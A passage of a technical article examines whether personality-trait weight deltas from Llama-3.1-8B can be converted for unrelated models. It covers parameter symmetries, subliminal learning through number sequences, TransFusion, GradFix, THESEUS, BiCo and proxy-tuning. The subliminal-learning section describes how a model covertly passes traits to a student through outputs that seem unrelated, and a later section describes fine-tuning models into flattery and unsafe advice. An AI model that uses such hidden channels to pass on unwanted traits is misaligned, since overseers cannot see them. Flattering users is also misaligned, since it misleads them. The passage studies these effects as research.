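| B with delta (1, 0) | (4, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| B with delta (0, 1) | (3, 2) | 4 | 3 |

On A, the delta raises the output for input 1 from 2 to 4 and doesn't change the output for input −1. On B, it raises the output for input −1 from 3 to 4 and doesn't change the output for input 1. Reordering the delta to match B's units restores the intended effect.

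The same swap explains why averaging two unrelated models can produce a model that performs worse than either. Averaging A and B gives input weights of (0.5, 0.5) and output weights of (2, 2). The averaged network still outputs 2 at x = 1, but at x = −1 it outputs 0, while A and B both output 3.

In a transformer, the design behind Llama and Qwen, the same freedom exists in every feed-forward part. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, write it as

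W₁′ = P W₁ and W₂′ = W₂ Pᵀ

where W₁ holds the units' input weights, W₂ holds their output weights, and P is a matrix that reorders the units. The two changes cancel, so the layer computes the same thing as before. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 units, and the number of ways to order them has more than 53,000 digits. Two training runs from different random starting weights have essentially no chance of ending up with the same order.

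Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint avoid this problem because they start with the same units in the same order. Light fine-tuning rarely changes a weight enough to alter what a unit does, so unit 5,000 does roughly the same thing in the Beethoven model as in the trait models.

### Rotated activations

The activations that pass from layer to layer, known as the residual stream, have a more general kind of freedom. In Llama-3.1-8B the stream is a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. Each layer takes its input from this list and adds its output back to it. If O is a rotation, a developer could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that uses it:

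W h = (W Oᵀ)(O h)

Here h is the stream and W is a matrix that takes it as input. The matrices that add to the stream need the opposite adjustment.

Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and a unit has input weights (1, 0), so its input is 3. A quarter turn changes the stream to (−4, 3) and the weights to (0, 1), and the input is still 3. Adding a delta of (0.5, 0) to the original weights raises the input to 4.5. Adding the same delta to the rotated weights gives (0.5, 1), and the input becomes 0.5 × (−4) + 3 = 1, so the delta lowers it by 2 instead of raising it by 1.5. If the delta is rotated too, to (0, 0.5), the input is 4.5 again.

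A quarter turn only swaps two positions and flips a sign, but most rotations mix every position with every other, so reordering the positions can't undo them.

Rotation works because normalisation, the only step between layers that might interfere with it, depends only on the stream's length. Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by the root mean square of its numbers, and a rotation doesn't change that value. RMSNorm also multiplies each number by a learned factor, which has to be folded into the next matrix before the rotation.

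Different attention weights can also compute the same function. The output of an attention head depends on its value and output matrices only through their product, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse doesn't change the output. The order of the heads doesn't matter either.

Theus and colleagues tested how much of the difference between separately trained models comes from these symmetries. Reordering alone often left a drop in performance along the line between two models' weights. When they also allowed rotations and a looser matching of attention heads, they found lines with little or no drop between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between image models. Some of the distance between unrelated models is therefore only a difference in coordinates. But their test measured overall performance, so it doesn't show that a trait delta would work after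 the same alignment.

### Features that one model lacks

Two models can also learn different things. Suppose that network C's units respond to the size of x but not its sign, so C gives 2.5 at both 1 and −1. Each output is only half a point from A's, so the two networks might count as similar under a loose test. But because no unit in C separates the two inputs, any change to C's output weights changes both outputs by the same amount. No reordering or rotation of A's delta can therefore raise C(1) without also raising C(−1).

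Something similar could happen with traits. Llama might represent sociability separately from politeness, while another model mostly represents them together. A delta that raised extraversion in Llama would then also raise agreeableness in the other model, even after a perfect alignment. Nobody has measured this for the Big Five, though models from different companies responded somewhat differently to Zhou and colleagues' persona prompts.

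### Training the traits again on Qwen

To get deltas for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned ten new models on the same Big5-Chat dialogues they had used for Llama, with half the batch size and twice the peak learning rate, and subtracted Qwen's original weights from each. They describe merging deltas only into models with the same backbone, and report no merges between Llama and Qwen.

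On Qwen, the trait scores rose and fell with the coefficient much as on Llama, and Sun and colleagues conclude that their findings extend across architectures. The result supports that conclusion for the training recipe, but it isn't evidence that the weights themselves transfer between architectures. They also report no tests on models fine-tuned from Qwen, so all their evidence about transferring deltas to other models comes from the Llama family.

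The two sets of deltas behaved differently when the researchers combined five traits by plain addition. On Llama, neuroticism was the hardest trait to control, with a correlation of 0.42 between intended and measured strength. On Qwen it was one of the easiest, at 0.63, and agreeableness was the hardest, at 0.41. The fine-tuning settings also differed, so the model may not be the only cause.

Retraining works where copying fails because it changes the right weights without requiring a map between A's units and B's. When only network B's output weights are trained to give 4 at x = 1, the update to each weight is proportional to its unit's activation. The activations at x = 1 are (0, 2), so only the second weight changes, which is the correct one for B.

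Training a new delta also takes little compute at this scale, around 13 GPU-hours for ten. A developer who has the dialogues therefore has little reason to borrow a delta from a 7- or 8-billion-weight model of another family. Borrowing would be more useful if the training data were private or the recipient model were much larger.

### Traits that pass through number sequences

Research on subliminal learning gives indirect evidence of how closely a trait can depend on one set of weights. In subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025, one model picks up a trait from another's output even though the output is unrelated to it. The evidence is indirect because the trait is passed on through text rather than a weight delta.

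Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard design:

1. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. The teacher receives a few numbers, such as 192, 437 and 362, and continues the sequence with up to ten more.
3. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining sequences without the system prompt.
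5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one of Feng's experiments, a student trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. A student trained on the same data with all its weights free to change did so only 3% of the time.

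### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher's change.

A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + δ the teacher's. Let J be the table of slopes that records how each output on some unrelated input changes with each weight. For a small δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

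Δ = η Jᵀ J δ

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher got its trait from one small gradient step, δ points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so to first order the student's step can't weaken the trait.

With different starting weights, the guarantee disappears. The student has its own table of slopes, J′, and its outputs already differ from the teacher's by some amount u that has nothing to do with the trait. The overlap becomes

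δ · Δ = η (J′δ) · (Jδ + u)

which can be positive or negative. If the student has another shape, J′δ isn't even defined.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, studied a case where the effect is easy to isolate. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, leaving some extra outputs untrained. A student network with the same starting weights as the first learned only to copy those extra outputs on random noise, yet it then recognised digits far better than chance. In their experiments, this worked only when the two networks shared starting weights.

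The theory guarantees the direction of the student's change but not its size. If δ doesn't affect the outputs on the unrelated input, Jδ is zero and the student learns nothing. Training also takes many steps, and Li and colleagues note that the exact symmetry breaks as the two models drift, although part of it remains. Student language models differ further from the theory because they usually learn from sampled text rather than the teacher's full outputs.

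### Teachers and students from different models

Several teams have tried to transfer a trait between unrelated language models, and it usually transfers weakly or not at all. Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Feng and colleagues did transfer a preference between different base models, but only weakly.

Skills behave similarly. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to unrelated instructions. Training on those answers made another copy of Qwen better at counting letters. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control student.

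Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* for why transfer between models is so hard. They think the student learns an activation direction close to the one that the teacher's system prompt produces. Adding that direction makes an owl-loving model's text about animals more likely, but it also shifts its choice of numbers in ways specific to that model. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B by steering each model with its own direction and checking whether it then predicted the other's text better. Steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences. Between two versions of OLMo-3-7B, steering improved prediction in every case.

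*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports this with an experiment that added the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. The transfer became stronger, presumably because the noise created more accidental links between numbers and animals, and both models shared them.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), the most systematic comparison, qualifies the idea that teacher and student must share a starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo used small pretrained models, mostly EleutherAI's Pythia-160M, and varied what teacher and student had in common. They measured how likely the student was to name the target animal, compared with control students trained on neutral numbers.

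| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (Pythia-160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

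In every row, more students beat the controls than chance would explain, so a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. But the gains between different models are small, and the medians leave out the runs that failed. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the student's language ability.

The second row is the most relevant to trait deltas. Its models started pretraining from identical weights and saw the same text in a different order, yet the median gain was about a sixth of that for identical models. Sharing random starting weights is therefore a poor substitute for sharing a pretrained checkpoint. In OLMo models, the median gain was 2.1 points with the same starting weights and different text, and 3.4 points with different starting weights and the same text.

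Tang and colleagues got better transfer between different models when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. But these probabilities include those for animal names, which means much of the signal is not really hidden. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing the animal names left almost no transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

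Ordinary text can also carry a preference from one model family to another. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions, and the researchers filter out every visible reference to that preference. Students from other families still pick it up. Later work attributes this to faint hints in the wording, which human readers and judge models can often spot. Any model that understands English can learn from such hints, but a weight delta has no meaning outside the weights it came from.

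Transfer between two families can also fail because the student model learns poorly from any teacher. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1 in their tests, so if a Llama student learned little from Qwen's numbers, this might be why. A proper control would be to train the same student on numbers from a Llama teacher. Tang and colleagues found that some models pass on preferences well but acquire them badly. For example, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them.

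Results also depend on the prompt and the training method. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student whose rate of mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the rate fell to 12.9% when they removed the system prompt used in training. They concluded that the effect depends on LoRA. Tang's team has since produced the effect in Pythia without LoRA, and Feng's team found that full fine-tuning needs far more data. So a null result from one prompt and one training recipe is weak evidence that nothing can pass between two families.

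### Similar behaviour from unrelated weights

Different families can still respond to the same training in similar ways. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on bad advice or flattery in one subject and measured how far the behaviour spread to other subjects. The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which has no attention layers.

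They converted each rate of bad behaviour to a probit, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to it on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The two rates then fell near a straight line:

probit(rate in another subject) ≈ α + β · probit(rate in the training subject)

With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe cooking advice about 31% of the time. If the medical rate were 90%, the cooking rate would be about 61%.

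For each of 14 pairs of subjects, one line fitted all five models with an R² of at least 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). In a harder test, which fitted the line on four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo was the clearest exception, with a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

The line predicts one behaviour from another in the same model. It doesn't predict how strongly a given dataset will affect a new model, and the absolute rates differed a lot between models. Mukherjee and colleagues also had to train every model separately, as Sun and colleagues did with Qwen. Their results suggest that a dataset can have similar effects in different model families, but they don't provide a way to copy the weight changes between models.

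The study suggests a rough way to match layers between models, by relative depth. When the researchers trained only three consecutive layers, unsafe advice spread less to other subjects the deeper those layers were. The models had between 28 and 64 layers, but for several pairs of subjects, their curves of spread against depth nearly coincided when depth was measured as a fraction of the total. Layer 16 of 32 may therefore have more in common with layer 40 of 80 than with layer 16 of 80. Flattery spread equally well from early and late layers, so this match may not hold for every trait. It also doesn't identify which weights within a layer to change.

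## Can a delta be converted for an unrelated model?

Researchers have converted skill deltas for use in separately trained models. The converted deltas gave the recipient from a few per cent to a little over half of the improvement that fine-tuning would have given. Most of these tests used image classifiers. No published conversion study appears to have used a personality trait or a value, and there are usually easier ways to get the same result for traits.

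Every method starts from a delta δ learned on model A and builds a version of it, π(δ), for model B:

θ(new) = θ(B) + α · π(δ)

The methods differ in how they build π(δ), how much data they need and whether B may have a different shape from A.

### Matching units one to one

If A and B have the same architecture, the obvious approach is to work out which unit in B does the job of each unit in A, then reorder the delta to suit. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, did this with a method named TransFusion. Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, worked out the same matching step for the kind of feed-forward layer that Llama uses. Each unit in such a layer has three lists of weights. The gate and up weights take in the residual stream, and the down weights add the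 unit's output back to it. For one layer, the procedure is:

1. Score how alike each unit i in B is to each unit j in A: s(i, j) = gate_B(i)·gate_A(j) + up_B(i)·up_A(j) + down_B(i)·down_A(j).
2. Give each unit i in B a partner p(i) in A, using each of A's units once, so that the sum of s(i, p(i)) is as large as possible. This is a linear assignment problem, and a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, solves it exactly.
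3. Reorder the delta. The changes that fine-tuning made to unit p(i) in A become the changes for unit i in B, in all three lists.
4. Multiply the reordered delta by α and add it to B.

With three units per model, the scores might look like this:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The algorithm pairs B1 with A2 and B2 with A1, for a total of 2.3. Taking the best single match first would pair B1 with A1 and leave B2 with A2, for a total of 1.8. If fine-tuning changed one weight in each of A's units by (+0.03, 0, −0.01), the algorithm's pairing gives B a delta of (0, +0.03, −0.01).

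A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 units, so step 1 produces about 206 million scores, which is manageable. Making the scores informative is harder. They compare weights position by position along the residual stream, so they aren't very informative until the positions of the two streams match, and matching the positions depends on how the units are matched. Nobody has an efficient way to solve for all the layers together. TransFusion solves for one layer at a time while holding the others fixed and repeats until nothing changes, which doesn't guarantee the best overall match.

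Mixing positions from different attention heads would change what the layer computes, so TransFusion first pairs whole heads and then matches positions within each pair. It pairs heads by comparing the singular values of their weight matrices. These don't depend on the order of the rows or columns, so the comparison works before the positions are matched.

TransFusion needs no data. Rinaldi and colleagues tested how well it transfers skills, mainly between two CLIP image models of the same shape but with different pretraining data. They fine-tuned the first model separately on four tasks and moved each resulting delta to the second. The table shows the second model's accuracy and how many points each method added or removed.

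| | Satellite photos | Textures | Traffic signs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B alone | 49.02 | 47.50 | 43.42 | 45.97 |
| Plain addition | −7.62 | −0.15 | −5.39 | −22.00 |
| TransFusion | +4.95 | +0.21 | +1.10 | +3.64 |

Reordering turned a harmful delta into a slightly useful one. But the fine-tuned versions of model A scored well above 95% on every task except textures (75%), so most of the skill did not transfer. On four text-classification tasks with CLIP's text encoders, scores rose by 2.5 to 6.5 points, from starting scores between 41% and 55%.

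TransFusion may order the residual stream differently at different depths. To keep the reordered model A working, it adds reordering steps to the connections that carry the stream past each layer. Model B has no such steps, so the pieces of the delta may not fit together there. The method also assumes that each unit has one counterpart, which is doubtful for models whose streams may differ by a rotation.

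Trying TransFusion on traits would require no new data. Mistral-7B has the same feed-forward shape as Llama-3.1-8B, and one matching between the two models would be enough for all ten trait deltas.

### A reasoning delta between two Llama models

Of these researchers, only Horoi and colleagues used modern chat models. Nvidia had built Nemotron-Nano, a model trained for long mathematical reasoning, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Horoi and colleagues took the difference between the two models' weights and added this reasoning delta to Tülu 3, with and without first aligning Tülu 3 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

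They matched feed-forward units as above. For attention, they looked for the rotation of each head's internal positions that brought the two models' weights closest together, and adjusted the relative sizes of two of the matrices. They tried computing these changes from the weights, which needs no data, and from the models' activations on public prompts.

| Model | Mean of six reasoning tests | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
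|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 20.7 | 83.5 | 28.3 |
| Reasoning delta, no alignment | 62.8 | 59.7 | 29.2 |
| Reasoning delta, aligned by weights | 64.0 | 60.1 | 29.2 |
| Reasoning delta, aligned by activations | 63.2 | 80.1 | 12.5 |

(The means come from the six scores that the paper prints. Its own column of averages is higher, with 29.3 for Tülu 3 and 63.3 and 64.4 for the first two merges.)

With plain addition, the delta raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's mean by 45.5 points and Tülu 3's by 42.1, so 93% of the effect was retained. Alignment by weights raised that to 95%, but the improvement came entirely from two short competition tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. On the other four tests, the aligned model scored very slightly lower on average than the model with plain addition.

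Tülu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both descend from Llama-3.1-8B, so the experiment doesn't show that alignment can connect unrelated models. When Horoi's team matched feed-forward units by weights, the best order was always the original one. They attribute this to the two models not having diverged enough for any unit to change places. Most of the gain from alignment came from the rotations.

The rotations may also change Tülu 3 slightly, even before anyone adds the delta. Llama turns each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position before it compares them, and an arbitrary extra rotation generally changes that comparison. The paper gives no scores for Tülu 3 after alignment alone, which would show whether this happens. It might help explain why alignment by activations lowered scores so much on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, though other causes are possible.

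A trait delta probably doesn't need conversion if the recipient has the same pretrained ancestor as the model the delta came from. The drop in IFEval from 83.5 to 59.7 also shows that a delta can keep nearly all of its intended effect and still make the recipient worse at following instructions.

### Keeping only the numbers that suit the recipient

*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) introduces GradFix, which deletes the numbers in the delta that seem likely to do harm in model B. It leaves the rest where they are, without looking for matching units.

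GradFix needs a few labelled examples of the task to decide which numbers in the delta to keep. For each example, it computes the gradient of model B's error, which shows the direction each weight should move to reduce that error. If the delta moves a weight in the direction that reduces the error for most examples, GradFix keeps that number. Otherwise, it sets the number to zero.

Suppose the delta for two weights is (+0.03, −0.02) and the gradient of the error is (−1, −2). To first order, the full delta changes the error by 0.03 × (−1) + (−0.02) × (−2) = +0.01, so it makes model B slightly worse. GradFix drops the second number because it would increase the error, and the error then changes by −0.03. With an accurate gradient and a small enough α, the remaining delta can't increase the error.

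The image test again used two CLIP models of the same shape, with five classification tasks as the skills. Average accuracy rose from 54.4% to 64.4% with one labelled example per class. Adding the delta directly gave 54.8%, and fine-tuning model B on the same few examples gave 59.9%. Full fine-tuning reached 94.7%.

It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the delta. Rinaldi and colleagues also tried a version that flips the sign of every number that conflicts with the gradient, instead of deleting the number. The delta then supplies only the size of each change. This version scored 64.2%, almost the same as GradFix, so most of the gain may come from the examples, with the delta helping to set the step sizes. Using the sizes from an unrelated delta would be a simple test.

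The language test moved deltas for five text-classification tasks from T5 v1.1 to FLAN-T5. With 50 examples per class, the converted deltas raised accuracy from 43.5% to 58.5%. Plain addition reached 42.1%, and full fine-tuning reached 89.4%. The two models are related, since Google built FLAN-T5 by training a version of T5 v1.1 further. Plain addition still failed, unlike in the Llama experiment.

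To transfer a trait, GradFix would need a few dialogues in which someone shows that trait. If the recipient model's extraversion then rose, the increase might come from the dialogues as much as from the delta.

### Models of different widths

Models with different widths have no matching positions to reorder or delete. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) matches their activations instead. Its method, THESEUS, runs the same inputs through both models and finds the rotation that brings A's activations as close as possible to B's. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution.

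For each weight matrix, THESEUS does the following:

1. Record the activations that go into the matrix in both models, H_A and H_B, with one row per token.
2. Compute C = H_Aᵀ H_B, which records how strongly each position in A varies with each position in B.
3. Factor C by singular value decomposition into U Σ Vᵀ and keep T_in = U Vᵀ. This is the rotation that best carries A's inputs over to B's.
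4. Repeat with the activations that come out of the matrix to get T_out.
5. Convert the delta: δ_B = T_outᵀ δ_A T_in.

If B is wider than A, T places A's smaller space inside B's larger one. Say A has two positions and B has three, and the activations show that A's positions 1 and 2 correspond to B's positions 2 and 3. Then

T = | 0 1 0 |
  | 0 0 1 |

If this T applies to both inputs and outputs, a change of 0.1 to the weight from input position 1 to output position 1 in A becomes a change of 0.1 to the weight from input position 2 to output position 2 in B. The converted delta doesn't change any weights to or from B's position 1, which has no counterpart in A. Maps between real models mix thousands of positions.

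Converting a delta from a wide model to a narrow one loses whatever part of the delta falls outside the shared space. If the trait depends partly on what was lost, no choice of rotation will recover that part of the trait.

Rinaldi and colleagues used THESEUS to move deltas for eight image-classification skills from a standard CLIP model to a wider one with different pretraining data. With 1,600 images to fit the maps between the models, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. Full fine-tuning reached 90.4%, so THESEUS achieved about a third of the gain from full fine-tuning. Padding the deltas with zeros to match the wider model's dimensions lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

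They also sent a random delta through the same maps, a control that GradFix lacks. This gained less than half a point, so nearly all the improvement must come from what A had learned. Fitting the maps requires no labels or training, though the researchers used labelled data to choose α.

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, changed one step. Under plain gradient descent, the delta for a weight matrix is a sum over training steps

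δ = −Σ η gᵀx

where η is the learning rate, x is the activation going into the matrix, and g is the gradient of the error with respect to what comes out. The input side of a delta is thus made of activations, but its output side is made of gradients. Their method, BiCo, therefore fits T_in to activations, as THESEUS does, and T_out to gradients. This requires a loss to differentiate, and so a small set of labelled examples.

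On the same pair of model shapes, BiCo used 100 images to raise average accuracy from 57.7% to 76.5%, which is 54% of the gain from full fine-tuning. THESEUS reached only 61.5%. If B were an exact rotated copy of A, activations and gradients would give the same T_out, and BiCo would have no advantage. The two models therefore evidently differ by more than a rotation, and the gradients show which differences matter for the task.

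THESEUS seems to have worked less well for Son's team than in its original paper, which reports a gain of 7.8 points from 64 images, compared with their 3.8 from 100. Part of the gap may come from α, which BiCo's tests don't tune. Both papers also compare the methods on two CLIP models of identical shape, where all four can run. The figures below are average accuracies with five examples per class, except that TransFusion and plain addition use none to convert the delta.

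| Method | In the THESEUS paper | In the BiCo paper |
|---|---|---|
| Model B alone | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| Plain addition | 60.6 | 54.2 |
| TransFusion | 61.5 | 63.7 |
| GradFix | 73.3 | 70.8 |
| THESEUS | 73.7 | 68.9 |
| BiCo | not tested | 80.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 92.3 | 92.9 |

Whether GradFix or THESEUS ranks higher depends on who ran the test. TransFusion does much worse than the methods that use examples in both columns, which suggests that weights alone give little information about which parts of two models correspond.

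### Different depths, and the tests on language models

Neither THESEUS nor BiCo has a proper method for models with different numbers of layers. Rinaldi and colleagues stretched a 12-layer CLIP model to 24 layers by inserting an average of the two neighbouring layers after each layer, which cut its accuracy to 8.5%. The delta computed from the stretched models, once converted, still improved the 24-layer recipient from 73.6% to 80.2%. Son and colleagues paired each layer with the one at the same relative depth and reached 83.2%. They report a starting score of 70.3%, but the eight results behind it average 73.0%, so the gain is about 10 points, not the 13 they report.

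Mukherjee's persona experiments are also tentative evidence for matching layers by relative depth. From Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-70B, this would map each of the smaller model's 32 layers to two or three of the larger model's 80. Adding the same layer's delta two or three times might make the trait too strong, so α would need retuning.

There is less evidence for language models. THESEUS and BiCo were both tested by moving skill deltas from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, which then only encoded text for a newly trained classifier. With 640 examples, THESEUS raised average accuracy from 57.9% to 79.9%. With 3,200 examples the gain was just 3.9 points, because the classifier could learn most of the task by itself. BiCo gained 12.3 points with 50 examples and 5.0 with 200. The converted deltas made T5-Large's activations more useful for the task, but the tests didn't include any text generated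 by the model.

In the only writing test, THESEUS moved a summarisation delta from FLAN-T5 to T5 v1.1 and improved the overlap with reference summaries by 36.5% relative to the unmodified recipient. But models of the same size from those two families are related, for the reason given above. So there is no clear case yet of a converted delta changing what an unrelated language model writes, which a trait delta would have to do.

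A trait might tolerate an imperfect conversion better than these skills did, just as it may tolerate more drift. But every image task had its own images for fitting the maps. Extraversion has no subject matter of its own, so its maps would have to be fitted on general conversation, and a rotation that fits conversation well on average may still fit poorly in the few directions that represent sociability.

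### Retraining the trait

Sun and colleagues needed 40 minutes on two A100s for each trait, or about 1.3 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that costs less than $3. The same dialogues also worked on Qwen.

The cost of training on a given set of dialogues grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so Llama-3.1-70B would need about 12 GPU-hours per trait, or $24 at the same price. Memory is the bigger obstacle. Training all the weights with Adam typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1.1 terabytes for the 70-billion-weight model, which requires at least 15 A100s with 80 gigabytes each. Training a LoRA adapter instead takes far less memory.

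Retraining also gives the full effect, while the best conversion of an image skill gave a little over half of it. The usual argument for conversion is that the training data may be gone, and Rinaldi and colleagues cite privacy rules and storage limits as reasons. They concede in the GradFix paper that transferring the delta would be unnecessary if the full dataset were available.

Losing the training data matters less for a trait than for a skill such as reading medical scans. Anyone who has the delta and its source checkpoint can rebuild the trait model, ask it thousands of everyday questions, and fine-tune the new recipient on the replies. Because the trait is visible in the replies, this method doesn't depend on the models sharing an ancestor, as transferring a trait through number sequences does. The recipient would also pick up the trait model's other habits, including any tendency to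 chat like a person, but so would a model given a converted delta.

### Moving an activation direction instead

An activation direction for extraversion in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, so converting it takes one map and not a pair for every weight matrix. With T fitted to the two models' activations at a chosen layer, as in step 3 of THESEUS, the direction for model B is

r_B = r_A T

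Rinaldi and colleagues note that other researchers have explored moving such interventions between models. The Llama and Qwen tokenisers split the same sentence into different pieces, which complicates the fitting. Averaging the activations over a whole reply avoids this problem, but each reply then supplies only one row of data, so many more replies are needed.

Usually, though, the direction can be recomputed instead of mapped. Someone who has the outgoing and reserved replies behind an extraversion direction can run them through model B and compute that model's own direction, with no training and no mapping error. Mapping makes sense mainly when only the direction is still available, or when it came from a search that took a lot of compute.

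Either way, turning the direction into a weight delta would take a further step, such as the conversion that *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* proposes.

### Combining the outputs of small and large models

A third alternative leaves the large model's weights and activations alone and adjusts its choice of each next token, an approach that some researchers call proxy-tuning. It needs two small models, one with the trait and one without:

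p(token) ∝ p_large(token) · [p_trait(token) / p_small(token)]^α

The ratio measures how much more likely the trait training made each token, and the method multiplies the large model's probability for that token by the same factor. In an invented example with two possible tokens, the small model gives "party" a probability of 0.30 and "book" 0.70, and the trait model gives them 0.60 and 0.40. The ratios are 2.0 and 0.57. If the large model starts at 0.25 and 0.75, multiplying by the ratios with α = 1 gives 0.50 and 0.43, which rescale to 0.54 and 0.46.

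The small models' knowledge of chemistry or history mostly cancels in the ratio, because trait training hardly changed it. The large model keeps its own knowledge, and only the probabilities of tokens that the trait affects should change much.

The models must share a vocabulary here, but they can differ in shape and depth. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B share one, so the ten existing trait models could steer the larger model without training or conversion. Running two 8-billion-weight models beside it adds about 23% to the computation per token. Llama and Qwen have different vocabularies, so using them together would need an extra step to translate between tokens.

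The user also needs the large model's full next-token probabilities, which many hosted services don't provide. The method applies the trait one token at a time, so it may change tone more easily than a plan that runs over several paragraphs, such as whether the model suggests a party at all.

Prompting is simpler still and works across model families. In Sun and colleagues' five-trait test, it also controlled interview scores better than merged deltas did.

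### When conversion would be worth its cost

Conversion makes the most sense when a delta's training data is gone and its owner can't generate new data with the trait model. For instance, a licence might forbid training on a model's outputs but allow changes to its weights. Data for a value can also be harder to regenerate than data for a personality. A sociable model shows that trait in almost every reply to ordinary questions, but a disposition not to leak private emails shows only in rare situations that someone would have to invent.

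Conversion could also help when there are many deltas to move, because TransFusion matches two models once and can then convert any number of deltas between them. A company with hundreds of deltas and a new base model might save a good deal of training. For ten traits at 1.3 GPU-hours each, the training saved would hardly make up for the time spent checking the results.

Conversion may also suit a recipient too large to fine-tune, because THESEUS only has to run the model forwards. However, the maps can be large. One feed-forward map from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-70B would have 14,336 × 28,672 entries, or 411 million, and each pair of matched layers needs its own map. BiCo and GradFix also compute gradients, which takes much of the memory that made fine-tuning difficult.

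Conversion can also shorten retraining. In the image tests, a model that started with a THESEUS delta needed 50 training steps to reach the accuracy that otherwise took 150. If conversion also saved about 100 steps when training a trait, Sun and colleagues' recipe would need 370 updates instead of 470 and take about 9 minutes less than its usual 40. The developer would still need the dialogues, and would have to fit the maps first.

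Existing methods are enough to test whether this works for personality. THESEUS could convert the high- and low-extraversion deltas from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with α fixed in advance and the maps fitted on ordinary conversations. The difference between the two interview scores would measure transfer, and a random delta converted with the same maps would show how much of any change is unrelated to the trait. Sun and colleagues have already trained extraversion directly into Qwen, so the results could also be compared with direct training, the comparison that matters most to a developer choosing between training and conversion.
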